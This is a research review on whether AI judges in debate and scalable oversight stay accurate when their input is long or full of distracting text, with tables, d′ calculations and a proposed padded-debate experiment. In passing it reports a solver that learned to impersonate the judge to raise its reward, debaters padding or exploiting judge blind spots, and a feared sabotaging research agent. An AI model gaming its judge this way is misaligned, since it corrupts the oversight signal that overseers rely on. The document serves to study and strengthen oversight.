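# Can AI judges in debate and scalable oversight cope with long or distracting context?

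## What does an AI judge do in debate and scalable oversight, and where does the long context come from?

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker supervisor, human or AI, correctly assess the work of a more capable AI system. Developers need these methods because of how they train language models. A model produces answers, a person or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Once the model writes programs, proofs or research reports that the supervisor cannot check in reasonable time, the scores begin to reflect how good the work looks.

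Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as one solution in 2018. Two AI systems argue over which answer is right, or whether a given answer is correct, and a judge picks the winner. The judge may be far less capable than the debaters. The hope is that a true claim is easier to defend against a capable opponent than a false one, so the judge can follow the argument to an answer it could not have found alone. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer. The judge can be a person, but in many experiments it is another language model. Here, "judge" on its own means an AI model.

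### One dispute, from question to reward

Suppose a company wants to know whether a sixty-page supply contract lets it cancel in the first year without a penalty. A strong model answers yes and quotes clause 14, which allows cancellation on thirty days' notice. A second copy of the model objects that clause 41 suspends clause 14 for the first twelve months. The first copy replies that clause 41 covers bulk orders only. The judge, a smaller, cheaper model, then reads the question, the answer and the exchange, perhaps with the contract attached, and decides whether "yes" is right. This setup is called debate. In consultancy, there is no second copy to object, so clause 41 may never come up unless the judge finds it.

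What the judge reads varies a good deal between experiments. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five arrangements on programming and logic problems, and their inputs form a ladder:

| Arrangement | What the judge reads |
|---|---|
| Direct question answering | The problem alone, which the judge must solve |
| Opening-only consultancy | The problem and a proposed answer |
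| Consultancy | The problem, the answer and the answerer's speeches defending it |
| Opening-only debate | The problem, the answer and a critic's first response |
| Debate | The problem, the answer and speeches from both sides |

Other researchers hide the source document from the judge and let the debaters quote from it. In the contract dispute, the judge would see only clauses 14 and 41 of the document. This keeps the input short, but the judge has to rely on what the debaters choose to quote.

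Experiments also differ in who picks the sides. In several early ones, the experimenters assigned the consultant the wrong answer to defend half the time. Judges in those experiments were less accurate under this kind of consultancy than under debate, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026). Elasky and colleagues let the answerer defend its own answer and the critic agree or disagree with it. This makes consultancy a stronger baseline, since nobody forces the consultant to argue for something false.

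The judge gives a verdict, often after writing out its reasoning. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked their judges to choose between two statements and give a confidence from 0 to 100 in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Elasky and colleagues asked only for a label of correct or incorrect.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, shows how a judge's verdicts can become a training signal. The researchers trained one model as both solver and critic on mathematics problems. A weaker model, which was not trained, judged whether the solver's final answer was correct. The researchers sampled eight verdicts per problem and averaged them, so if six favoured the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's 0.25. The training algorithm then made higher-reward solutions and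 critiques more likely. Apart from penalties for bad formatting and overlong critiques, the reward came entirely from these verdicts. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

A judge can accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one. If it accepts the false "yes" about the contract, training reinforces whatever produced that answer, including the omission of clause 41. If it rejects a correct answer, good work goes unrewarded and learning slows. Elasky and colleagues therefore consider wrongful acceptance the more serious error for training. Kenton and colleagues saw an extreme case in runs without a critic, where the solver learned to insert commentary that impersonated the judge. Rewards rose while accuracy fell, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the solutions contained such commentary.

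In debate training, wrongful rejection does more harm than this account suggests, because every vote against a correct solution also rewards the critic for a bad critique. Kenton and colleagues saw this in preliminary experiments, where critiques grew much longer without a word limit and the critic won on almost every problem.

### Tokens, the context window and attention

A language model processes text in units called tokens, and a hundred English words come to about 130 tokens. The judge's context is everything in its input (instructions, question, source material, answer, transcript). The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take in at once. Windows of several hundred thousand tokens are now common, and some models accept a million. The sixty-page contract, at perhaps 40,000 tokens, fits easily.

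The judge may still not make good use of clause 41 once it is in the window. For each token it writes, the model gives every earlier token a weight, known as attention, that sets how much that earlier token contributes. The weights add up to a fixed total, so the more weight the rest of the input gets, including a dozen other clauses about cancellation, the less is left for clause 41.

### Where the length comes from

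Source material is potentially the largest part of a judge's context. Kenton and colleagues list summarising long documents and summarising coding-agent trajectories (step-by-step records of what an AI programmer did) among the tasks that most need scalable oversight. Much of the debate literature has used QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset with shorter passages that average about 5,000 tokens. In the experiments where debate did best, the judge was not shown even these passages.

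The answer an AI judge evaluates can be a single number, a program or a whole document. The UK AI Security Institute envisions a deployment, described below, in which an AI agent works for twelve hours and returns something like a research paper. An 8,000-word paper is roughly 11,000 tokens, and the debate about it adds more.

Debate transcripts have been short so far. To hold the attention of human judges, Carro and colleagues gave each debater three turns and asked for no more than 100 words a turn. A full debate therefore has at most about 600 words, or 800 tokens. Kenton and colleagues limited each critique to 50, 100 or 150 words because they had found that their AI judge favoured long critiques. They acknowledge that a critic with 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle error. Anyone who applies debate to a real research paper will feel pressure to allow more words.

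The judge's own reasoning also adds to its context, because a language model writes one token at a time and each new token depends on all those before it. Any mistakes in the reasoning become part of the context too. In the runs without a critic, the written response of Kenton and colleagues' judge began at around 3,000 words, several times the length of a complete debate in Carro and colleagues' experiment. Over training it shrank to 500 words, and the checking became more superficial. The shorter length may not have caused this, since the solver was learning to manipulate the judge over the same period.

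By these figures, the contract dispute involves about 40,000 tokens of contract, 800 of debate and 4,000 of the judge's reasoning. The contract is about eight times as long as the rest combined, yet many debate experiments have left the source document out of the judge's input.

### What the case for debate needs from its judge

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. They propose to train the agent through debate until honesty is its best strategy, and to keep training it while it is in use. They do not think anyone can make the argument convincingly yet. One thing it still lacks is what they call good human input, meaning that the judgements that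 settle the debates must reward correct answers reliably enough.

Buhl and colleagues imagine a procedure that would write out every argument and counterargument on a question and have a simulated human judge assess each line of dispute. This would take far too much computation to run, but debate is supposed to reach the same result by following just one line. For the result to be true, the judgements at the ends of those lines have to be sound, which Buhl and colleagues divide into two claims. Human judgement must have only limited systematic error about the world, and the AI model that stands in for the human must have only limited systematic error about human judgement. An AI judge that copes badly with long inputs would break the second claim. Buhl and colleagues' main worry about that claim is a model that misrepresents human judgement on purpose, but a judge that accidentally overlooks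 part of a long input does the same harm.

Buhl and colleagues worry only about systematic errors, which lean one way, because they expect random errors to wash out over the course of training. If a judge misses a decisive clause now and then, whichever side needs it, training mostly becomes noisier. But if the judge misses the clause whenever one side surrounds it with irrelevant quotations, a debater can cause the error at will, and training will reward the debater for doing so. In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris, the cognitive scientist on AISI's alignment team, describes this danger for human judges, whose blind spots debaters can target with their arguments. He proposes juries as a partial remedy but warns that they can amplify a bias that the jurors share. The same caution applies to averaging eight verdicts from one AI model. Averaging reduces random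 sampling error, but if all eight verdicts overlook the same clause, the average is still wrong.

Scalable oversight protocols break a hard task into smaller ones and rely on a single human to judge each one clearly and correctly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) questions whether this is possible in research, where experts may still disagree about some of the smaller tasks, even when the text is short.

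UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, the part of its research agenda on human supervision, lists limited attention among the causes of systematic human error, alongside idiosyncratic priors, cognitive biases, reasoning flaws and moral blind spots. AISI wants to know how to design evaluation to minimise the harm from these flaws, and whether giving raters more time to reflect helps or hurts. It also says that oversight protocols depend on stability, meaning that small changes in the input should not produce drastically different outputs. It calls for experiments on how small perturbations affect the protocols in practice, and knew of no earlier work on that question.

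Buhl and colleagues use "stability" more narrowly, to describe a computation whose outcome is robust to small changes in its input probabilities. Adding a page of irrelevant text to a judge's input would therefore test something related to their assumption, but not the assumption itself. AISI asks these questions mainly about people. The perturbation experiments it wants have human subjects, and AI models appear chiefly as the systems being supervised or as assistants to the human raters.

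Khan and colleagues, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), examined the 161 wrong verdicts among 953 given by human judges. Inattentiveness, which covers misreading the debate and failing to notice key evidence, contributed to 25% of the wrong verdicts in debates and 11% of those in consultancies. Because judges were wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies, inattentiveness contributed to wrong verdicts at nearly the same rate in both, about 3% of all debates and 2.4% of all consultancies.

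*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the question about perturbations. In the study, 369 people each judged one debate about a detective story. In most of the debates, Liu and colleagues had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit a bias, such as the preference for longer arguments. On average, the rewriting moved verdicts towards the altered side, whether or not that side was right, by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The effect of the verbose rewrites, taken separately, was not statistically significant, and those rewrites added a supporting reason as well as extra words. Liu and colleagues also kept only rewrites that had already swayed at least one AI model, so the average covers only rewrites chosen because they seemed likely to work.

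None of this necessarily applies to AI judges. Carro and colleagues showed debates from the same collection to people and to AI models. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 declined from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the decline fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The debates were about 600 words long, so if the decline is real, length probably didn't cause it.

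## What would count as a judge being robust to long or distracting context?

In the contract dispute, the judge should reach the same verdict whether it reads clauses 14 and 41 alone or with the rest of the sixty pages. Checking that the verdict stays the same when the other pages are added is not a sufficient test, because a judge that accepted every answer would pass.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, argue that a sound judge changes its verdict when an edit changes the right answer and keeps it otherwise. They tested seven AI judges on whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence for them. When they set the judges' thresholds so that verdicts stayed the same under about 95% of purely stylistic edits, the judges responded to only 32% of the edits that changed the right answer. A test that used only stylistic edits would have made these judges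 look reliable.

Robustness here means that a judge's ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones stays stable when someone adds material that should not change the verdict. This ability, called discrimination, differs from a general tendency to accept or reject arguments. A judge that guesses on both short and long inputs is also stable, so a claim of robustness means little without the judge's score on the short version.

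### Five things that "long context hurts" can mean

People use the phrase for several different problems, which can occur together in one long transcript.

| Problem | How it would look in the contract dispute |
|---|---|
| Length effect | The judge misses how clause 41 limits clause 14 once the input is 40,000 tokens longer, even if the extra tokens are blank space |
| Distraction effect | Other clauses about cancellation mislead the judge, though the same amount of blank space would not |
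| Position bias | The judge prefers "yes" when it comes first and "no" when the order is reversed |
| Verbosity bias | The judge sides with whichever copy of the model wrote more |
| Harder task | The right answer depends on six clauses and a price schedule, where before it depended on two clauses |

The effects of length and distraction are hard to separate because adding ordinary text to a prompt adds both. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) separated them by inserting filler between the evidence and the question in short problems. They first used essays, then whitespace, and finally masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it. They still found losses when the filler was masked, and its content cannot explain those losses. They also tried placing the evidence right next to the question, to test whether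 the distance between the two was to blame. They asked two of the models to recite the evidence word for word, which helps distinguish a model that cannot find the evidence from one that finds it but reasons badly.

Position bias concerns the order of the competing answers, which is separate from the location of the decisive evidence. For example, the decisive clause in a contract could be on page 1 or page 35, whichever answer comes first. If the judge catches the clause on page 1 but misses it on page 35, the effect of length or distraction depends on where the evidence is.

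A judge can show verbosity bias even in a short context, such as when comparing a 50-word critique with a 150-word one. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, debaters with higher word limits did better with AI judges, but a longer argument may also be a better one. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, avoided this problem by padding answers with a fixed, generic string of text, so any votes gained must be due to the extra words.

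A judge that does worse only because the task is harder has not failed at robustness. Any reader, human or AI, has more to do when the answer depends on six clauses than when it depends on two. Many long-context tests require a model to combine scattered evidence, so a low score may reflect the difficulty of combining it as much as the length of the input. Du and colleagues kept their evidence in one continuous block for this reason. Shortening the input helps a distracted judge if it removes irrelevant pages, but not if it removes any of the six clauses, which the judge needs.

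### Measuring discrimination

Accuracy mixes discrimination with the tendency to accept. Signal detection theory, which psychologists have long used to study how people detect faint signals, separates them. Call it a hit when the judge accepts a valid argument and a false alarm when it accepts an invalid one. The measure of discrimination, d′ (pronounced "dee-prime"), is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

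The function z converts a percentage into the point on a bell curve that has that percentage of the area under the curve to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(90%) is about 1.28. Percentages below 50 give negative values, so z(10%) is about −1.28.

The formula is based on a model in which each argument leaves the judge with an impression of some strength, and the judge accepts the argument if the impression passes a threshold. Valid arguments leave stronger impressions on average, but some invalid arguments leave stronger impressions than some valid ones. d′ is the distance between the averages for valid and invalid arguments, measured in standard deviations. When d′ is zero, the judge cannot tell valid arguments from invalid ones. The criterion c measures where the threshold lies and equals minus half the sum of the same two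 z values. A negative c means that the judge accepts arguments readily.

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of valid arguments and 10% of invalid ones on short inputs. Its d′ is 1.28 − (−1.28), or about 2.56. Here are two ways it might change on long inputs, with accuracy worked out for a set in which half the arguments are valid:

| Input | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
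| Short | 90% | 10% | 90% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Long, discrimination lost | 70% | 30% | 70% | 1.05 | 0 |
| Long, threshold lowered | 97% | 27% | 85% | 2.49 | −0.63 |

With 70% hits and 30% false alarms, the judge has lost more than half its discrimination. With 97% hits and 27% false alarms, it separates valid from invalid almost as well as before and has mostly become more willing to accept. Accuracy alone would not distinguish this change from a loss of discrimination, because a judge with 85% hits and 15% false alarms is also 85% accurate but has a d′ of only 2.07.

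Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, found this kind of shift in real judges. Fourteen AI models judged the same answers to questions about images with and without an explanation attached. With an ordinary justification, they rejected 29.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 42.4% without an explanation. They also rejected fewer of the correct answers (12.6%, compared with 23.3%), so accuracy fell by less than two points. The criterion moved clearly towards acceptance, and average d′ showed no clear change.

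The experiment's controls matter as much for the question of length. Vacuous explanations, which had the form of an explanation but contained nothing about the question, moved the judges slightly towards rejection, and explanations borrowed from a different question moved them strongly towards it. So the mere presence of extra text can't account for the extra acceptances. All these explanations were short, though, so the experiment gives little evidence about what 40,000 tokens would do.

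### Why the remedies differ

Suppose the company wants its judge to accept no more than 10% of invalid arguments on long inputs, as it did on short ones. The company can require more confidence before counting a verdict as an acceptance. This works well for the judge whose threshold dropped, because a d′ of 2.49 still allows about 89% hits at 10% false alarms. For the judge that lost discrimination, the same correction cuts hits to about 41%, so most good work goes unrewarded. That judge needs help telling valid arguments from invalid ones, such as better training or a shorter or less distracting input.

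Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, showed that developers can move the threshold separately from discrimination. They studied whether language models know when to act, for example whether to run a humidifier in a very dry room. On one existing test of when to call a software tool, two models had nearly the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, although one rarely called the tool and the other called it most of the time. The researchers made models more likely to act by adding a fixed adjustment to their internal activations. Training models to imitate their own adjusted versions had the same effect, with no significant change in sensitivity, the paper's term for discrimination. Training on correct answers raised sensitivity but also moved the threshold.

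A threshold correction also assumes that all long inputs shift the judge by about the same amount, which may not hold in debate. If padding makes the judge more likely to side with the debater who wrote it, the size and direction of the shift depend on who pads and how much, so no single threshold suits every case. The judge's d′ could still look adequate in a test where both sides padded equally.

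### Some cautions about d′

The simple formula for d′ assumes that impressions of valid and invalid arguments are equally spread out. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three small models on factual questions, using the probability each model gave its own answer as the measure of evidence. The spreads were unequal in all 42 conditions. When the spreads are unequal, d′ can change a little just because the threshold moved, so a fall from 2.56 to 2.49 is weak evidence that a judge has become worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones.

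A better approach is to ask the judge for a graded score and count the hits and false alarms at many cut-offs. Chen and colleagues did this to compare judges at the same level of stability. Carro and colleagues collected 0-to-100 confidence ratings, which would allow the same analysis.

The formula also gives no finite value when a rate is 0% or 100%, because z is infinite there. This happened in debates on 120 logic puzzles, where Elasky and colleagues' Gemini 3 Flash judge rejected no correct answers. The usual fix is to add half a verdict to each count before calculating the rates. Small samples make d′ imprecise even at less extreme rates. With 100 valid and 100 invalid arguments, a d′ of 2.56 has a margin of error of about ±0.5.

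In many debates, the judge chooses between two answers rather than accepting or rejecting a single argument. The same calculation works if a hit means choosing the first answer when it is right and a false alarm means choosing it when it is wrong. The criterion then measures position bias, and dividing d′ by the square root of two makes it comparable with d′ from the accept-or-reject version.

### The padded-debate experiment

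To test a judge's robustness directly, researchers could take a few hundred finished debates about answers they already know to be right or wrong. They would give the judge each debate in its original form and in padded versions, keeping the wording of the arguments the same.

| What varies | Possible versions | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 1,000, 10,000 or 40,000 added tokens | How fast discrimination falls, if it does |
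| Kind | Whitespace, unrelated prose, or related but irrelevant clauses | Whether length alone does harm, or what the text says |
| Place | Before the debate, between speeches, or after the debate | Whether the harm depends on where the arguments end up |
| Author | Neither side, the side that is right, or the side that is wrong | Whether padding wins votes for the side that supplies it |
| Order of answers | Original or reversed | Position bias |

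Every combination, plus the unpadded debate in both orders, comes to 164 versions of each debate, or 32,800 verdicts for 200 debates. Few researchers could pay people to read that much, but an AI judge could do it, and a smaller selection of versions would be enough to answer most of the question.

The effect of padding on a judge's accuracy can depend on which side adds it, which is easy to overlook. Liu and colleagues allowed for this by altering the correct side's speeches in some debates and the wrong side's in others. Suppose a judge is right in 80% of unpadded debates, and padding raises a side's chance of winning by ten percentage points. Accuracy rises to 90% when the correct side pads and falls to 70% when the wrong side does. An experimenter who averaged the two results would get 80% and conclude that padding was harmless.

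The comparison should match each padded debate with its own original. Suppose padding changes 30 of 200 verdicts from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. The 160 unchanged verdicts don't show whether padding helps or hurts, and McNemar's test, a standard test for paired data, can be used to check whether a split of 30 to 10 could easily be chance. Looking at valid and invalid arguments separately then shows what went wrong. If the judge starts accepting arguments of both kinds that it previously rejected, its threshold has dropped. If it starts rejecting valid arguments and accepting invalid ones, it has become worse at telling them apart.

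Some verdicts will flip for reasons unrelated to the padding, so the judge should also see the unpadded debates twice to measure how often this happens. Cai and colleagues used vacuous explanations for a similar purpose. Of the answers that judges had called definitely incorrect, 10% were accepted with a vacuous explanation, compared with 36–39% with a plausible one. Without that baseline, the effect of plausibility would have looked larger than it was.

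Someone also has to confirm that the padding is irrelevant. An extra clause about cancellation might change the contract's meaning, in which case the judge would be right to change its verdict. Chen and colleagues relied on human annotators to decide which edits changed the right answer, because using a model's opinion would have made the test circular. The experiment also needs their opposite condition, in which the edit does change the right answer. In some padded versions, the researchers would rewrite clause 41 to cover bulk orders only, which makes "yes" correct for an ordinary order. A judge that still rejects "yes" has stopped tracking the clause that determines the answer.

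The software around the judge can produce false results too. Yang and colleagues ran debates in which the program recorded a vote for answer A if it could not read the judge's first verdict, and repeated the previous verdict if it could not read a later one. They had not saved the raw responses, so they could not tell how much of a large change in accuracy came from the debate. If long inputs make a judge more likely to produce unreadable output, a rule like this would make a formatting failure look like position bias.

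### Why extra rounds are a different test

Researchers have compared debates with different numbers of rounds, but adding a round brings new arguments as well as a longer transcript. The critic may finally explain the flaw in an answer, or the answerer may talk the judge out of a correct objection. If a good rebuttal helps the judge as much as the extra length hurts it, accuracy stays the same and the effect of length goes unnoticed.

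Elasky and colleagues' small Qwen3-4B judge accepted more answers, both right and wrong, when it read the later speeches, but their counts imply that its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones barely changed (d′ was about 1.41 before and 1.38 after). Those speeches included the answerer's defence of its own work, which could explain the shift even if length had no effect. *MADRAG (2026)*, on automated essay scoring, reports a sharp drop in scoring agreement after a second round of debate. It suggests that wordiness, drift and contradictions between distant passages jointly caused the drop, though only wordiness is close to a pure effect of length.

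A third transcript, made of the short debate followed by neutral text as long as the rebuttals, would help separate these causes. The gap in the judge's performance between the short debate and this neutral version measures how much the added text hurts, and the gap between the neutral version and the debate with real rebuttals measures what the new arguments contributed.

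## Do longer inputs and distracting passages make language models less accurate?

Most research on padding concerns models that answer questions or solve problems, and these models usually become less accurate as the input grows. Meaningless filler reduces the stronger models' accuracy only slightly on simple questions, but passages about the same topic as the question reduce it considerably more.

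### Length without distraction

In the best-known early result, *Lost in the Middle* (2024), Nelson Liu and colleagues found that models used information at the start and end of a long input more reliably than information in the middle. In *Same Task, More Tokens*, published the same year, Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg found that models became less accurate on reasoning problems when the input was lengthened but the problem stayed the same. Researchers commonly attributed such losses to failed retrieval, meaning that the model had not found the relevant passage in its input.

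Du and colleagues tested that explanation with five models. They chose problems models usually solve when the input is short: arithmetic word problems, multiple-choice exam questions, small programming exercises, and a task of their own in which the model reads the values of fifty variables and adds three of them. When two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, recited the evidence and the question, the researchers counted any difference from the original as a failure.

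When essays lengthened the input to 30,000 tokens, Llama still copied out 970 of 1,000 exam questions perfectly, about as well as it did with the short versions, but its accuracy on those questions fell by 24.2%. Accuracy fell more on the variables task, even with a shorter input. At about 7,000 tokens, it had fallen from 96% to 37%, while Llama's copying score had dropped by only 8 points.

In one of the paper's examples, a problem states that x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 plus 46. 25,000 spaces separate these statements from a question about x3. The model computes that x2 is 100, but three steps later its output states that x3 cannot be found because the value of x2 is missing. A judge that failed in the same way could quote clause 41 correctly and then ignore it when deciding the contract dispute.

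Accuracy generally fell less with whitespace than with essays, but it still fell. The test with masked filler covered only the two open models, and the commercial ones were tested with whitespace. The table gives accuracy without filler and with 30,000 tokens of it.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, masked filler | Mistral 7B, masked filler | GPT-4o, whitespace | Gemini 2.0, whitespace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
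| Adding three variables | 97% → 47% | 66% → 32% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Arithmetic word problems | 86% → 67% | 65% → 49% | 88% → 81% | 83% → 89% |
| Exam questions | 63% → 42% | 54% → 42% | 82% → 81% | 82% → 78% |
| Programming | 57% → 7% | 35% → 27% | 68% → 65% | 86% → 84% |

Du and colleagues report losses of 13.9% to 85% across their experiments. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 fell outside that range, losing at most seven points at this length and sometimes nothing. The results for the fifth model, Anthropic's Claude, are harder to interpret. Its score on the four-option exam questions fell from 82.2% to 14.6%, below the 25% expected from random guessing, so refusals or unusable answers probably account for part of the fall. The paper also lists identical figures for Claude on the variables task and on programming, which looks like a copying error. The evidence for large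 losses from length alone therefore comes mainly from two small models released in 2024.

When the evidence came directly before the question, after 30,000 tokens of whitespace, Llama's accuracy still fell by up to 20% and Mistral's by up to 17%. The distance between evidence and question therefore cannot be the only cause. Masking the filler hides the extra tokens from the model but leaves the evidence 30,000 positions from the question, while placing the evidence next to the question removes that distance but leaves 30,000 blank tokens visible. "Length alone" can thus mean either distance or the amount of visible text, and a judge reading a whole contract has to cope with both.

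In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) used a task closer to a judge's work than adding three numbers. They gave five models the full text of US Supreme Court decisions that had explicitly overruled earlier ones. The dataset has 236 pairs of cases, and the median decision is 17,607 words long, or about 23,000 tokens. The texts included dissenting opinions, so a model had to distinguish the court's decision from individual justices' arguments against it.

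When asked which earlier case a decision had overruled, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a fully correct answer 73% of the time and GPT-5 71%. The other three models scored between 1% and 33%. Some wrong answers named a case that the decision discussed but did not overrule, which is the kind of error a distractor causes. Others left out one of several overruled cases or named a case that appeared nowhere in the text.

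The researchers also supplied the right case and asked whether the decision had overruled it. Out of 236 answers, GPT-5 gave "true" 178 times, "false" 55 times and "unknown" three times. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave "true" 100 times, "false" five times and "unknown" 131 times. Gemini could often name the overruled case unaided, so its "unknown" answers seem to reflect a strict threshold for answering "true" more than an inability to find the passage.

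Both models also rejected every claim that the earlier case had overruled the later one. The dates alone are enough to reject such a claim, so the test gives no useful false-alarm rate and cannot show how well the models tell true claims from false ones. It does not isolate the effect of length either, because Zhang and colleagues did not compare the full decisions with shortened versions. GPT-5 also did worse on older decisions, getting 82% right for those since 1954 but only 35% for those before 1882, although the older group contained just 17 pairs.

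### Distracting passages

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) varied the content of the added text. Their benchmark, NoisyBench, has four versions of each of eleven existing tests. The tests cover reasoning, tool use, alignment (for example, whether a model's answers show social bias) and answering questions about documents. One version has no added text. The other three add a random document, an unrelated chat history or a hard distractor, which a language model wrote for that particular question. The researchers removed examples in which the added text could help with the answer, leaving 2,766 per version. The table gives each model's average score.

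| Model | No added text | Random document | Unrelated chat | Hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

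Hard distractors lowered every model's average score the most. The relative losses ranged from 30% for gpt-oss-120b to 81% for the 8B DeepSeek model, but the averaging method exaggerates them. Lee and colleagues used the harmonic mean, which one very low score can pull down sharply. Most of the 81% comes from one tool-use test, where the 8B model's score fell from 10.2% to 0.8%. The ordinary average of that model's eleven scores falls from 48% to 27%, a loss of about 45%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the ordinary average falls from 80% to 57%, a loss of 29%, compared with the 38% reported in the paper.

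Gemini 2.5 Pro lost the most accuracy on tests that require facts from several documents. On one of them, MultiHop-RAG, its score fell from 84% to 81% with a random document and to 33% with a hard distractor. On competition mathematics, its score fell from 87.7% to 83.2% with a hard distractor, slightly better than with a random document. Other models did not follow the same pattern. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 70% to 41% on MultiHop-RAG with a random document but only to 63% with a hard distractor. One model's results with a given kind of padding therefore don't reliably predict another's.

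Lee and colleagues also argue that random text alone can undermine alignment. They cite Gemini 2.5 Pro's fall from 94% to 60.5% on a test of social bias, but their table lists the 60.5% under hard distractors. With a random document, the model scored 90%.

The researchers sorted pairs of questions and distractors into five groups by how similar they were in meaning. As similarity rose, accuracy fell and the models wrote longer reasoning. Longer distractors did not lead to longer reasoning, which suggests that the models were responding to the similarity and not to the amount of text. The researchers think a model keeps checking a passage that looks relevant even when it contains nothing useful.

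They also conclude that more reasoning tends to make answers worse when distractors are present. But they compared different pairs of texts, so a confusing distractor could have caused both the extra reasoning and the error. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025), which tested eighteen models, provides some evidence against the claim that reasoning itself causes the errors. Models with an extended reasoning mode were more accurate when it was switched on, with or without irrelevant text, although they were still less accurate when irrelevant text was present.

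Hong and colleagues work at Chroma, which sells search technology for AI applications and so has a commercial interest in shorter inputs. In one test, they hid a sentence about the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate in a long text, and asked the model what the advice was. Each distractor was a similar sentence with a crucial difference. In one, the advice came from a high school classmate, and in another, the narrator no longer thought the advice was the best.

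A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop grew with the length of the input. Some distractors lowered accuracy much more than others. In the contract dispute, clause 14 acts as a distractor because it would be the right clause to rely on if clause 41 did not suspend it for the first year.

When the models failed, Claude models tended to report that they could not find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a wrong answer with confidence. Lee and colleagues measured a model's uncertainty from the probabilities it assigned to its own words, and found that uncertainty rose steadily as they increased the number of hard distractors from zero to ten. This measure might therefore give some warning that a judge is distracted, though the wording of its verdict might not.

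In a more realistic test, Hong and colleagues asked models questions using either full chat histories, which averaged 113,000 tokens, or extracts of about 300 tokens that contained everything needed to answer. Every model did better with the extracts. The full histories contained both unrelated conversation and misleading passages, so the gap combines the effects of length and distraction. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the dates it needed were not in the history, although they were.

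In the hidden-sentence tests, the position of the sentence made no notable difference across eleven positions, so the weakness described in *Lost in the Middle* does not appear in every task. Models also did better when the researchers shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text than when they left them in order. Hong and colleagues have no explanation for this. The sentences in contracts and debate speeches are in order, so an experiment that pads them with shuffled sentences might underestimate the harm.

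### How much distraction it takes

NoisyBench compared kinds of distraction. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) varied the amount of distraction while keeping the input length fixed. Each input contained a passage with the answer to a factual question, and passages of 100 to 150 tokens filled the rest. Easy filler repeated sentences such as "The grass is green." Random filler came from arbitrary Wikipedia articles. Hard distractors were Wikipedia passages that a keyword search returned for the question but that did not contain the answer. The researchers used another model to check that the answer was absent. They tested four open models on inputs of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, with 200 questions per setting.

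To find out whether the harm comes early, they calculated

share of loss = (A₀ − A₁₀) / (A₀ − A₁₀₀)

where A₀, A₁₀ and A₁₀₀ are the model's accuracies when hard distractors make up 0%, 10% and 100% of the filler. If every hard distractor did equal harm, the share would be 10%. These are the results for 128,000-token inputs on one set of questions, Natural Questions, with easy filler making up the remainder:

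| Model | No hard distractors | 10% hard | 100% hard | Share of loss in the first 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.5% | 29.0% | 23.0% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.0% | 45.5% | 32.5% | 63% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 91.5% | 84.5% | 77.5% | 50% |

The paper's text attributes 58% of Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy loss to the first 10% of hard distractors, but its accuracy figures give 63%, and 58% is the result for Llama 3.1 8B. Across all four sets of questions at this length, the first 10% accounts for between 58% and practically all of the loss in those two models, and between 22% and 67% in the larger Qwen3-Next 80B. The estimates for the larger model are rough because its total losses are only 12 to 21 points and each accuracy has a margin of error of about five points. The early drop is still clear in the smaller models, and Gao and colleagues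 attribute it to hard distractors competing with the right passage for attention.

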